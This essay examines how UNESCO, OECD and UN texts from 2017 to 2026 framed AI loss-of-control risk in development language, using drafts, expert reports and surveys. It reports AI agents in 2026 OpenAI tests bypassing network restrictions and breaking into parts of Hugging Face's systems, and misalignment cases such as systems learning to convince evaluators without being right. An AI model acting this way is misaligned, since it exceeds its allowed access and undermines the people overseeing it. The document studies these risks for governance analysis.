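# How Intergovernmental Reports Turn Superintelligence Risk into Development Language

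## What are the two ways of describing AI risk, and how can one tell that one has replaced the other?

Since about 2017, the United Nations (UN), its education and science agency UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mostly rich countries) and the Group of 77 (G77, a bloc of developing countries at the UN) have issued reports, principles and resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these documents concern biased decisions, jobs, unequal access to technology and help for poorer countries. Over the same years, however, some researchers have warned that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, perhaps for good.

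Officials and diplomats may have rewritten the warning about control as a problem of development, or they may have been pursuing a different subject all along. Deciding which is true requires documents and some care about what they can prove.

### The argument about superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument about it in 1965, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and added the proviso that the machine would have to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The singularity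 is the supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or steer events.

The case for worrying about control doesn't need a singularity, though a singularity would speed everything up. It runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build AI systems that can plan and act for long stretches with little supervision.
2. Training leaves some of these systems with goals that their developers never intended.
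3. The people in charge fail to notice, or notice and cannot stop the system, because it hides what it is doing or has too much access.
4. The harm is severe, and nobody can undo it.

Newcomers tend to find step 2 strange because they don't see why a highly intelligent system would pursue something its makers didn't want. Some moral philosophers have held that it wouldn't, since more rational beings should better understand what is right. Nick Bostrom and others reply that intelligence and morality are independent (the "orthogonality thesis"), so a brilliant system could still have terrible aims.

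Other mechanisms are more mundane. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can arise. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. When researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place and then moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

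According to Bengio and colleagues, a misaligned system becomes uncontrollable only if it has sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that AI agents still could not operate on their own for long enough. That judgement was soon outdated. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that between May and July 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests at the AI company OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps. People stopped the agents, so the episode falls well short of step 4.

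Experts disagree about how likely that last step is. Bengio and colleagues report that some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch bad behaviour in time. Critics of the singularity go further and ask whether it is a myth. They also object that its proponents treat intelligence as a single quantity by which every mind can be ranked, without saying much about what intelligence is.

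Even the central term, loss of control, has no settled meaning. Here it means that people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own, the definition the UN's scientific panel gave in September 2026. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe cases in which a system actively undermines control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers cases in which people passively cede control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes work on the subject for often not defining control at all. When documents are compared, a sentence about officials who rely too heavily on automated advice could therefore count as a warning about loss of control under the Singapore definition but fall outside the scenarios that Bengio and colleagues examine.

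This vocabulary is not a neutral baseline either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how the company first understood the intrusion as a security issue and later attributed it to models using "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that this kind of wording draws investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from the decisions of the managers who built and ran the test environment. So a text can leave out "rogue AI" and still deal seriously with the danger, for instance by holding the company accountable for it.

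### Where development language comes from

Development language describes AI in the vocabulary of the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims in the 2030 Agenda that UN members adopted in 2015. Its stock words are inclusion, access, skills, jobs, divides and capacity-building (helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need to use and govern a technology). Diplomats were using much of this vocabulary decades before the 2030 Agenda.

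The UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Right to Development* in 1986, with 146 states in favour (United Nations legal library). Article 1 calls development an "inalienable human right" and entitles every person and all peoples to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" it (Humanium's copy, 2013). The preamble adds that equality of opportunity belongs to nations as well as to individuals. Someone working in this tradition will see a country shut out of a major technology as denied something it is owed, which is a stronger claim than a request for aid.

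The next source is the argument over the digital divide, the gap between people and countries with good access to computers and networks and those without. According to Digital Watch's *Building the Information Society*, the first phase of the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in December 2003, aimed to narrow this gap. In the summit's declaration (2003), the 175 countries there committed themselves to a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented Information Society".

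With "AI" in place of "Information Society", the sentence could come from a UN text of the 2020s. But the concern has grown. The AI divide is the gap between countries in access to AI and in the ability to build, test and govern it. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. The panel worries that a country relying on foreign models can use AI and still end up "losing practical control" over its standards, its safeguards and how well the AI suits local needs.

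The panel uses "control" in that quotation to mean a country's control over technology that foreign firms supply. A safety researcher who writes about losing control usually means people losing control of a machine. Anyone who counts hits for "control" in UN documents will mix up the two meanings.

The two vocabularies overlap in places. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that for India and the global South "AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". Institutional readiness matters for safety because a country with no one able to test a model has to take its maker's word that the model is safe.

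### Who controls the wording

A missing sentence means different things in different kinds of document, because different people had the power to remove it.

An expert report is a text whose authors answer for it personally and which governments do not negotiate. The UN's scientific panel works this way. According to the United Nations' answers to common questions about the panel, the Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Since then, the members have decided what to write. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations says the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Governments therefore influence such a report mainly through their choice of authors. The authors also restrain one another, because the *Preliminary Report* rests on "broad consensus"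 and a claim that only a few members hold will be hard to include.

Staff write secretariat and agency reports, and the organisation's leadership approves them. Member states don't vote on the wording, but they set the organisation's mandate and fund it, and staff know this when they choose a subject.

A negotiated text is a resolution, declaration or compact whose wording governments have agreed line by line. Disputed words stay in square brackets until governments agree on them. Drafts from the 2003 summit show this process. An early World Summit on the Information Society draft (2003), entirely in brackets, promised a "people-centred, inclusive Information Society" in its opening sentence and tied development to ending poverty and hunger in a separate one. By 5 November, the words "development oriented" had moved into the opening promise in an informal paper from the president of the preparatory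 talks (World Summit on the Information Society, 2003). The World Summit on the Information Society's *Draft Declaration of Principles* (2003), dated 14 November, was still entirely in brackets. Governments adopted the declaration on 12 December. The final version contains the three-part phrase but doesn't show that one part started out in another sentence.

Phrases that survive this process last a long time. Diplomats call them agreed language, and can reuse them in later texts because everyone has already accepted them. In 2024 Digital Watch, an observatory of internet policy, tried updating the 2003 declaration. Its *Amended WSIS Policy Documents* changes "Information Society" to "digital society" and "information and communication technology" to "digital technology" in the opening, and keeps most of the other wording there.

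A chairs' summary is an account of a meeting that its chairs write and participants do not formally adopt. The official report of the World Summit on the Information Society includes the *Declaration of Principles* (2003) among the resolutions and puts the chairperson's summaries of the round tables in an annex. A government can disown a sentence in the annex by pointing out that it never agreed to it, which is harder to do with the declaration.

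### Four things that can happen to a concern

Suppose an expert sends a UN drafting group this sentence: "Governments must be able to stop an AI system that escapes human control." The table shows four things that could happen to it.

| Outcome | The finished text | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by another concern | "Governments must help all countries gain access to AI." | A draft or source text with the original sentence, and a later version with the new one in its place |
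| Absorbed into a broader term | "Governments must ensure human oversight of AI." | The same trail of versions, or a statement from the drafters that "human oversight" includes stopping runaway systems |
| Placed beside other concerns | "Governments must be able to stop an AI system that escapes human control, and must help all countries gain access to AI." | The finished text |
| Never taken up | "Governments must help all countries gain access to AI." | All the drafts, none of them with the original sentence, and the submissions, to see who proposed what |

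A finished report can read exactly the same whether its drafters replaced a concern or never took it up. Finding out which happened requires the drafts and submissions, which organisations don't always publish.

Much of the commentary on AI governance proves less than a reader might assume. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that existing rules deal with discrete problems such as consumer safety, data protection and privacy, and leave out human extinction. It calls for states to act before the science is certain, because waiting could make the harm irreversible. The paper's survey is evidence that extinction is missing from the rules, but it does not show that anyone removed it.

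Another of their examples is hard to classify. They write that the European Union's AI Act does not address the risk of a system escaping human control, yet it requires mechanisms for safely deactivating certain systems. That could be called absorption, but a stop button is also a sensible requirement for a faulty medical device, and one can't tell from the Act's text which danger its drafters had in mind.

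Placement beside other risks is easier to establish. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's scientific panel names loss of control in its own entry in a chapter on AI agents, and also covers the AI divide, jobs and children's rights. The entry alone doesn't show how much weight the risk carries, since a summary of a long list may leave out any one item.

The clearest removal in these documents runs in the opposite direction. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition, after covering them all in 2025. They acknowledge the change in a footnote and say they wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier and complement broader assessments, including the UN panel's. Because readers can also compare the two editions, this is about as strong as evidence of a removal gets. Proving a removal doesn't establish the motive, but the evidence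 here suggests a division of labour, with no sign that anyone was hiding an awkward subject.

A paragraph in a UN resolution may be blander than a warning in an expert report simply because governments had to agree to it, while the report needed only its authors' agreement. To show that the warning changed on its way into the resolution, one has to show that the people drafting the resolution were working from the report.

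### The case that nothing was translated

The rival hypothesis is that these organisations had their own agenda before the idea of superintelligence reached them, and carried on with it. The dates favour this view. UN members proclaimed the right to development in 1986 and settled their language on the information society in 2003. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), a paper on governing superintelligence, dates its first version to 2016. An organisation that had spent decades on education, poverty and access would be expected to ask about them when AI came along, as it had with the internet.

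Bostrom and colleagues themselves treated the two subjects as largely separate. They expected the problems of governing superintelligence to differ in many respects from those that dominated debate about nearer-term AI, and they took its arrival as an assumption, without arguing that it was probable. An official reading them at the time could reasonably have concluded that this was somebody else's department. (The separation was never complete. One of the four headings in their list of policy aims is "allocation", which takes in economic equality.)

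The hypothesis is weaker because the warning arrived fairly early. In September 2018, UN News covered a UNESCO round table on AI and opened its story with the fear that general AI might develop into superintelligence, "escaping human control", so the idea was known inside the UN system by then. But a UNESCO official could have read about this fear in the news without ever seeing it raised in a proposal during drafting.

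The rival hypothesis, that the development language comes from a separate agenda, also needs evidence. Its supporters would need to show that the development wording in an AI text follows wording the organisation already used, and that nobody raised loss of control with the drafters. A single ignored submission on loss of control would disprove the second claim. The drafters would still never have taken up the concern, but only because they had seen it and left it out. The answer may also vary by organisation and year. A separate agenda is almost certain for anything written in 2003, but for texts written after 2018 it needs checking against the drafts.

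## How did UNESCO and the OECD treat superintelligence when they wrote their AI standards?

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, grew out of several years of work by the agency's own advisers. Enough drafts survive to show how governments changed the experts' text. The OECD has left fewer records, but in 2024 it changed its principles in a way that bears directly on switching AI systems off.

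### The robotics report of 2017

UNESCO's work began with a report on robotics ethics, adopted in September 2017 by its World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a group of independent experts. According to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*, the idea came from Pugwash, a movement of scientists best known for opposing nuclear weapons. That helps explain the commission's attention to armed drones and autonomous weapons.

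UNESCO's *COMEST ziņojums par robotikas ētiku* (2017), the Latvian edition of its report on robotics ethics, covers machines that turn on humanity in its history of robots, among the myths and films. The commission summarized the plot of *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play in which manufactured workers destroy almost all of humanity, and then discussed *The Terminator*. It then remarked that real robots had developed much more slowly and modestly than fictional ones.

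Later in the report, the commission described two extremes in the public debate. Transhumanists hope to improve human beings with technology and perhaps merge humans with it. Bioconservatives want to protect human life and dignity from too much technology, and some of them expect modern Western societies to collapse. The commission found both positions too abstract and radical to help judge actual robots. It preferred questions such as which robots people want in their homes, how much work to hand over to robots, and whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill.

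The argument about superintelligence is separate from both extremes. A person can fear that a trained system will pursue the wrong goals without wanting to merge with machines or thinking that the West is in decline. But people did lump them together. A speaker at a UNESCO session on robot ethics, held shortly after the report came out, told the Social Trends Institute that hype could be a problem and criticized "Elon Musk and transhumanists" in the same remark. That was one speaker's opinion, but it suggests how a commission could set transhumanism aside and think it had dealt with superintelligence too.

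The commission did take unpredictable machines seriously. A deterministic robot follows a fixed program, so its makers can in principle know what it will do, however complicated it is. A cognitive robot learns from experience and adjusts its own algorithms, so people can predict its decisions only statistically. The commission warned that such a robot's actions could be catastrophic outside the environment where it learned. The coin-collecting agent described earlier is a harmless example of the same problem.

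They proposed different rules for different machines:

- **Deterministic robots:** ordinary law and technical standards would be enough, and the manufacturer would answer for any harm.
- **Cognitive robots:** codes of practice and the precautionary principle would apply as well, and designers, makers, sellers and users would share responsibility.
- **Machines that might seriously injure or kill someone:** a person should be able to take over.

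For that last group, the commission wanted designers and regulators to consider how much autonomy was reasonable and how much "meaningful human control" to keep. Citing the researchers Matsuzaki and Lindemann, it observed that roboticists have two conflicting jobs, making robots autonomous and making them safe.

The danger in these passages comes from a machine that nobody can fully predict. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on a more severe case, in which a machine actively works against human control. The passages are still a recognizable warning about control. The same report also contains development language, and in it the commission asked whether industrial robots would open a new gap between developing and developed countries.

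### The round table of September 2018

A year later UNESCO held a round table with the broad title "Artificial Intelligence: Reflection on its Complexity and Impact on Society". UN News introduced its story about the event with the fear of superintelligence "escaping human control", but the reporter attributed that fear to "some legislators and technologists", not to anyone on the panel. The story is therefore poor evidence that UNESCO's guests debated the idea.

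The host was Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher at Twente University and a member of COMEST. The commission's robotics report had drawn on his work, including the view that technologies come between people and the world and shape what people do in it. On that view, one should ask how a care robot will change nursing, rather than whether it can equal or replace a nurse.

This is a sensible way to study a hospital, but it works less well for superintelligence, because the worry is about a machine that might not need people to carry out its plans. The advisers who did the preparatory work for UNESCO's later drafters had a principled reason to look at present uses first, though their philosophical approach did not bind the drafters.

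### How UNESCO chose its subject

COMEST followed the robotics report with a *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2019. That November, UNESCO's member states asked for a global standard, using the study as their technical basis.

UNESCO staff summarized the study for the standard's drafters in *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020). The commission considered the most central ethical issues to be AI's implications for culture, education, scientific knowledge, and communication and information. It added peace, sustainability, gender equality and the particular challenges for Africa.

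The first part of that list closely matches UNESCO's mandate because the commission had picked the issues most central to the agency's "field of competencies". Loss of control doesn't obviously belong to an agency for education, science and culture, so a drafter could leave it out without forming any opinion on whether it was likely.

Staff also gave reasons for UNESCO's involvement that were older than the debate about advanced AI. The World Summit on the Information Society had asked the agency to lead work on the ethics of the information society. Staff wanted to counter growing digital and knowledge divides and to bring the global South into the discussion. They also mentioned that most developing countries lacked the capacity for comprehensive risk assessments of new technologies, which is as much a safety problem as a development problem.

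The planned instrument was a UNESCO recommendation, which governments do not ratify. UNESCO invites them to apply it and to report on their progress, generally every four years.

### What governments changed

An expert group wrote the first version in the spring of 2020, and a public consultation that summer drew more than 50,000 comments. The experts revised their text and in September sent governments UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). After written comments and negotiations, by 25 June 2021 governments had a new version, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Its preamble, scope and aims are nearly identical to those of the adopted text, so the important changes to these parts came in the nine months between the two drafts.

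| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Governments' draft, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "weaponization" is on the list of ethical issues | "dual use" and "security and policing" are on the list, and "peaceful use" is an aim |
| Access | "no one should be left behind" | "no country and no one should be left behind" |
| Innovation | Ethical concerns should not hamper "innovation" | They should not hamper "innovation and development" |
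| Competition | AI strategies should not follow only "national and commercial interests and economic competition" | National AI strategies should follow "ethical principles" |
| Scope | "ethical issues related to AI" | Only those "within UNESCO's mandate" |
| Commitment | States should apply the provisions | States should apply them "on a voluntary basis" |

Governments also added the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development and the 2030 Agenda to the preamble, though the experts had cited neither. Their changes generally added development language and loosened commitments.

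The preamble, scope and aims of the experts' draft don't mention "superintelligence" or "singularity", so governments had nothing of the kind to remove there. The word "control" does appear, but in the definition of AI, as one of the things an intelligent system does, and in a description of robots with sensors and moving parts.

The change on competition is the most interesting one for safety. The experts wanted international cooperation partly to keep commercial and national rivalry from driving AI strategies. Rivalry matters for loss of control because a company or country in a race has a reason to cut its testing short. Governments replaced this warning with wording about getting everything possible out of AI, "especially in the area of development". Development language did replace a warning in this case, although the warning was about competition. The drafts don't show who asked for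 the change, and a rich country with large AI companies would have had as much reason to want it as a poor country hoping for access.

The change to "weaponization" was milder. It became "dual use," a broader and vaguer term for technology with both civilian and military applications, but the new aim of peaceful use kept the subject in the text.

According to one sentence in the scope section, which the negotiations left almost unchanged, AI systems could "in the long term" challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency" and raise concerns about human autonomy, worth and dignity. This was an obvious place to mention losing control of advanced systems, but the experts wrote about what it means to be human instead.

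### What the Recommendation contains

The adopted text does have a principle on human oversight. It says that people may cede control to an AI system in limited contexts, but they keep both the choice to do so and the responsibility. As a rule, they should not cede life-and-death decisions. A human should have the final say when the effects of a decision would be irreversible or hard to reverse.

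These limits are substantive, and they continue the commission's 2017 concern with keeping people in charge. They fit best when someone knowingly delegates a decision, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic program. They fit less well in cases like that of the OpenAI agents that bypassed network restrictions in 2026, because no one had chosen to give the agents that access. A rule about who makes the final decision only helps if someone knows a decision is needed.

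UNESCO's Recommendation covers bias, work and inequality in more detail. It warns in its preamble that AI can embed and worsen biases, and its principles call on developers and users to make all reasonable efforts to avoid discriminatory results. The chapter on the economy and labour calls on governments to assess AI's effects on jobs and help workers retrain. The Recommendation also aims to promote "equitable access" to AI knowledge and the sharing of AI's benefits, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries.

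The preamble defines a country as left behind if it lacks either fair access to AI or protection against AI's "negative implications". A government that wanted help with dangerous systems could rely on the protection clause as written.

Since 2021 UNESCO has concentrated on putting the text into practice. Its main tool is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a set of questions that governments use to review their own laws, skills and infrastructure for AI. UNESCO is also involved in the secretariat of the UN's scientific panel.

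Of the four outcomes set out earlier, "never taken up" fits superintelligence best. The first version drew more than 50,000 comments, so someone probably raised the idea, and the drafters may well have seen it and left it out. The older worry about unpredictable machines seems instead to have been absorbed into human oversight. COMEST's reports were an acknowledged basis for the Recommendation, so that link is more than a resemblance.

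### The OECD's principles, 2019 and 2024

UNESCO's experts listed the OECD's work among the frameworks they were building on, but governments later replaced the list with a general reference. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, with the support of its 36 members at the time and six other countries. The principles called for AI that is robust, secure and safe, and for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", but they did not address superintelligence.

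Governments revised the Principles in May 2024. They replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". They also added to the principle on safety that there should be mechanisms for people to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

This provision, like the stop button in the European Union's AI Act, could be meant for ordinary faults. But "undesired behaviour" could also cover misalignment, where a system behaves in ways its makers never wanted even though no part of it is broken. The provision applies only "as appropriate", and it assumes that the mechanism will work, which is in doubt when a system hides what it is doing.

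In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", which made it hard to describe a goal that no developer had intended. In November 2023 it replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives", partly to cover systems that can learn new objectives.

It is therefore reasonable to read the 2024 revision as a case of absorption. The evidence for this is somewhat stronger than for the EU Act, but it remains unproven without the drafting record.

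### The expert group on AI futures

The OECD went further in an expert report, *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, which its expert group on AI futures published in November 2024. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written at length about keeping advanced AI under control, co-chaired the group. The members collected possible benefits, risks and policies, then chose ten of each as priorities.

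The ten risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation, intrusive surveillance, the concentration of power, and greater inequality or poverty within and between countries. Loss of control is not listed separately. The closest entry is misalignment, described as unexpected harm from inadequate methods of aligning an AI system's objectives with human preferences and values. The group also listed races to develop AI that leave too little investment in safety. Governments had removed a concern of this kind from UNESCO's preamble three years earlier.

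Inequality and misalignment appear in the same list of concerns. The policy priorities are similarly mixed, and include retraining workers, researching alignment, trying to slow competitive races, and restricting uses of AI that cross a red line.

This priority list records what a selected group of experts thought important. It doesn't measure how likely each risk is, and governments did not negotiate it. It does show that misalignment was a respectable subject inside the OECD by 2024.

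### Counting incidents

The OECD also approaches risk by counting what goes wrong. In May 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 the OECD followed with a common reporting framework that has 29 criteria for describing each case.

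These definitions do not depend on why a system caused harm. The intrusion at Hugging Face would qualify if it damaged property, whether one blamed a misaligned model or the managers who ran the tests. Officials can therefore record an event without first settling an argument about rogue AI. But unless someone records that an AI agent acted outside its instructions, the case may be counted with ordinary security breaches, and it would be hard to see whether agents were doing this more often.

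A database of past harm is also a poor guide to the most severe form of loss of control, which would be unprecedented. Near misses are more informative, so it matters a good deal whether companies report hazards as well as incidents.

In June 2026 the OECD sent a written submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states. The OECD recommended its definitions, incident framework and monitor of AI incidents and hazards as a shared basis for discussion. It cited its principle on human oversight but did not mention loss of control.

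The OECD had a chance to raise superintelligence when the UN asked, on its form, whether the Dialogue's themes missed any "cross-cutting or emerging issues". The OECD replied that the theme of social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications would capture most of them. It then suggested discussing AI agents, open models, and the benefits of AI in government, health, finance and education.

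Much of the submission uses development language. The OECD linked governance gaps in poorer countries to shortages of connectivity, data, skills, computing power and money, and called on development banks and aid agencies to help. By then, its own expert group had been treating misalignment as a priority for more than a year.

The silence may have mundane explanations. The UN had fixed the themes in advance and limited most answers to 300 words. The OECD also had an institutional interest, since it asked three times for the Dialogue to avoid duplicating existing work, much of which is its own. Submissions like this partly serve to promote an organisation's work, so one would expect them to feature finished products. Readers therefore can't infer an organisation's views on loss of control from what it sends to a UN consultation.

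### Rich club, universal membership

Neither the OECD's 2019 text nor UNESCO's 2021 text deals with superintelligence. These two make the fairest comparison because governments agreed both before ChatGPT made AI a subject of general alarm. If poorer countries had used their majority at UNESCO to push loss of control off the agenda, the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, should have kept it on. But rich countries writing largely among themselves had not brought up superintelligence either, which counts against that explanation.

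By 2024 the OECD's AI standard had a provision on overriding AI systems, and UNESCO's Recommendation had nothing as explicit. Timing alone could explain the difference, even though the two organizations also have different members. The OECD had reopened its text after a year and a half of public argument about catastrophic risk, and UNESCO had not reopened its own.

Besides wealth, the memberships differed in which leading AI countries they included. The United States belongs to the OECD but had left UNESCO when the Recommendation was adopted, and China belongs to UNESCO but not to the OECD. Neither organisation therefore had both of the countries with the most advanced AI industries as members when it adopted its standard. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The organisations also have different roles. The OECD advises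 on economic policy, where product safety is a familiar topic, while UNESCO's members expressly limited their text to the agency's mandate.

Two organisations are too few to separate all these influences. It would help most to know which government or official proposed the OECD's sentence on overriding and decommissioning AI systems, and what danger they gave as the reason.

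## How did the UN get from warnings of existential risk in 2023 to agreed texts about development?

In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, said that the people who had built generative AI had declared it "an existential threat to humanity" and compared the danger to nuclear war. "We must take those warnings seriously," he said. Moments later he added that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing", and he spent the rest of the briefing on disinformation and hate speech. The press noticed the same emphasis. The "monster" in the headline of Lederer (2023), *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a ‘monster’ of hate and lies*, refers to harm spread through social media.

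By August 2025 governments had agreed four UN texts on AI, and none has a passage on losing control of advanced systems. Development and the risk of extinction had appeared in the same speech at the beginning, and the negotiations also weakened some of the development proposals. It is therefore too simple to say that diplomats turned a warning about extinction into a programme for development.

### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

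The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) told members that the creators of generative AI had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Without action, he said, "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations". He welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one possible model. The body would monitor risks, but also offer governments expertise and support AI tools for sustainable development. He closed by asking for AI that "bridges social, digital, and economic divides".

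Two outside experts also spoke. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI development to building engines without understanding combustion, and asked governments to invest in ways of testing AI systems. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said, "Both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction." Of the long-term risk, he said that people had given superintelligence no "practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution might take decades.

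The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) shows a poorer country raising concerns about both control of AI and access to it. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that AI might soon "no longer be safely controllable" and described models improving themselves in a continuous loop, which was well beyond what the models of 2023 could do. He proposed a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. In the same list of proposals, he asked advanced countries to share their technology with those that had less of it.

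Ecuador's delegate raised the alignment problem by name, asking how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us", and called for a legally binding framework. China's delegate wanted people to be able "to press the pause button at critical moments". He also demanded equal access for developing countries and attacked the "exclusive small clubs" of certain developed countries.

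The American statement had nothing comparable on control, but listed misinformation, bias and inequality, malicious cyber operations and human rights abuses. Britain announced a summit on AI safety for that autumn, but its statement focused on weapons, disinformation and strategic stability. Albania's delegate called people who warned of a risk to civilisation "more alarmist".

Russia's delegate doubted that the Security Council should discuss AI. He talked at length about the digital divide, noting that 89 per cent of people in Europe had internet access against 25 per cent in low-income countries, and then opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. His speech combined development language with resistance to international control, but Mozambique's delegate also used development language and proposed a treaty.

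UN staff then condensed two hours of speeches into a short public summary, *Artificial Intelligence*. It leaves out Guterres's sentence about existential risk and keeps his remarks on bias and divides. Whoever shortened the Secretary-General's speech likely kept the lines closest to the UN's usual work. Nobody was keeping existential risk out, since the summary does report Zeng's warning about extinction.

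Several delegates also cared about where the discussion would continue. Brazil warned against treating AI too much as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit. Ghana also wanted the wider membership involved. Most of the Assembly's members are developing countries, and it prefers to adopt texts like these by consensus. A warning that persuaded a few members of the Council would have been much harder to adopt there.

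### An advisory body and its brief

In October 2023 Guterres launched a High-level Advisory Body on AI. At the press conference, he described watching an AI-made video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, which he doesn't speak (United Nations, *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*).

The body's members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. They included Zeng; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who has funded research on existential risk; and Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI. The members already knew the argument about superintelligence when the body began writing.

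Under their brief, they could make recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but they had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives".

The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023. After the introduction, the report discussed a "global governance deficit" and then "opportunities and enablers". It also proposed sorting the risks of AI by who is vulnerable to them, and the members kept this idea in their final report, published under the same title in September 2024. They called listing every AI risk "a fool's errand" and wanted policymakers to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable.

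This approach is useful for showing, for example, that a hiring program can work well for most applicants and badly for a minority. But it suits loss of control poorly, because the severe version would endanger everybody at once and no group stands out as the one to protect. The final report sorts risks under individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. It lists "loss of human autonomy" under individuals, alongside manipulation and surveillance, and has no heading for humanity as a whole. A drafter could use this scheme in good faith and never reach the subject Zeng had raised in the Security Council.

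### What the experts told the Advisory Body

The Advisory Body asked for a survey of expert opinion, which the United Nations ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries, and about half were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group (a UN grouping that includes the United States, Canada and Australia). They rated how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Eight of the results are below.

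| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Harm to workers | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |
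| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Loss of control ranked second from last, which an official could fairly have cited as a reason to concentrate on other things. But 42 per cent of the experts were worried about it. That is a large share, and only ten points below the share worried about harm to workers, which UN documents discuss often.

On the survey's scale from 1 to 5, Western experts gave unintended autonomous actions an average of 2.95, their lowest score for any of the 14 harms, while experts from the rest of the world gave them an average of 3.28. The non-Western experts were more worried about most of the harms, but this gap was one of the largest. The survey and the speeches by Mozambique and Ecuador make it hard to argue that only the West worried about loss of control.

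The respondents are not a random sample of AI experts, because the UN drew up the invitation list from its own networks and from referrals. The category also combined loss of control with deceptive behaviour by AI agents. The 18-month horizon is the most important limitation, because someone who expected dangerous systems in 2027 had good reason to answer "not concerned". That period ended in November 2025, about half a year before the OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

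MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, covered a longer period and worse outcomes, with different results. Experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. According to MIT Sloan, they put AI with dangerous capabilities among the five most likely sources of the most severe harm. Damage of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is well short of extinction, so comparing the two surveys can't establish how much opinion changed between 2024 and 2026.

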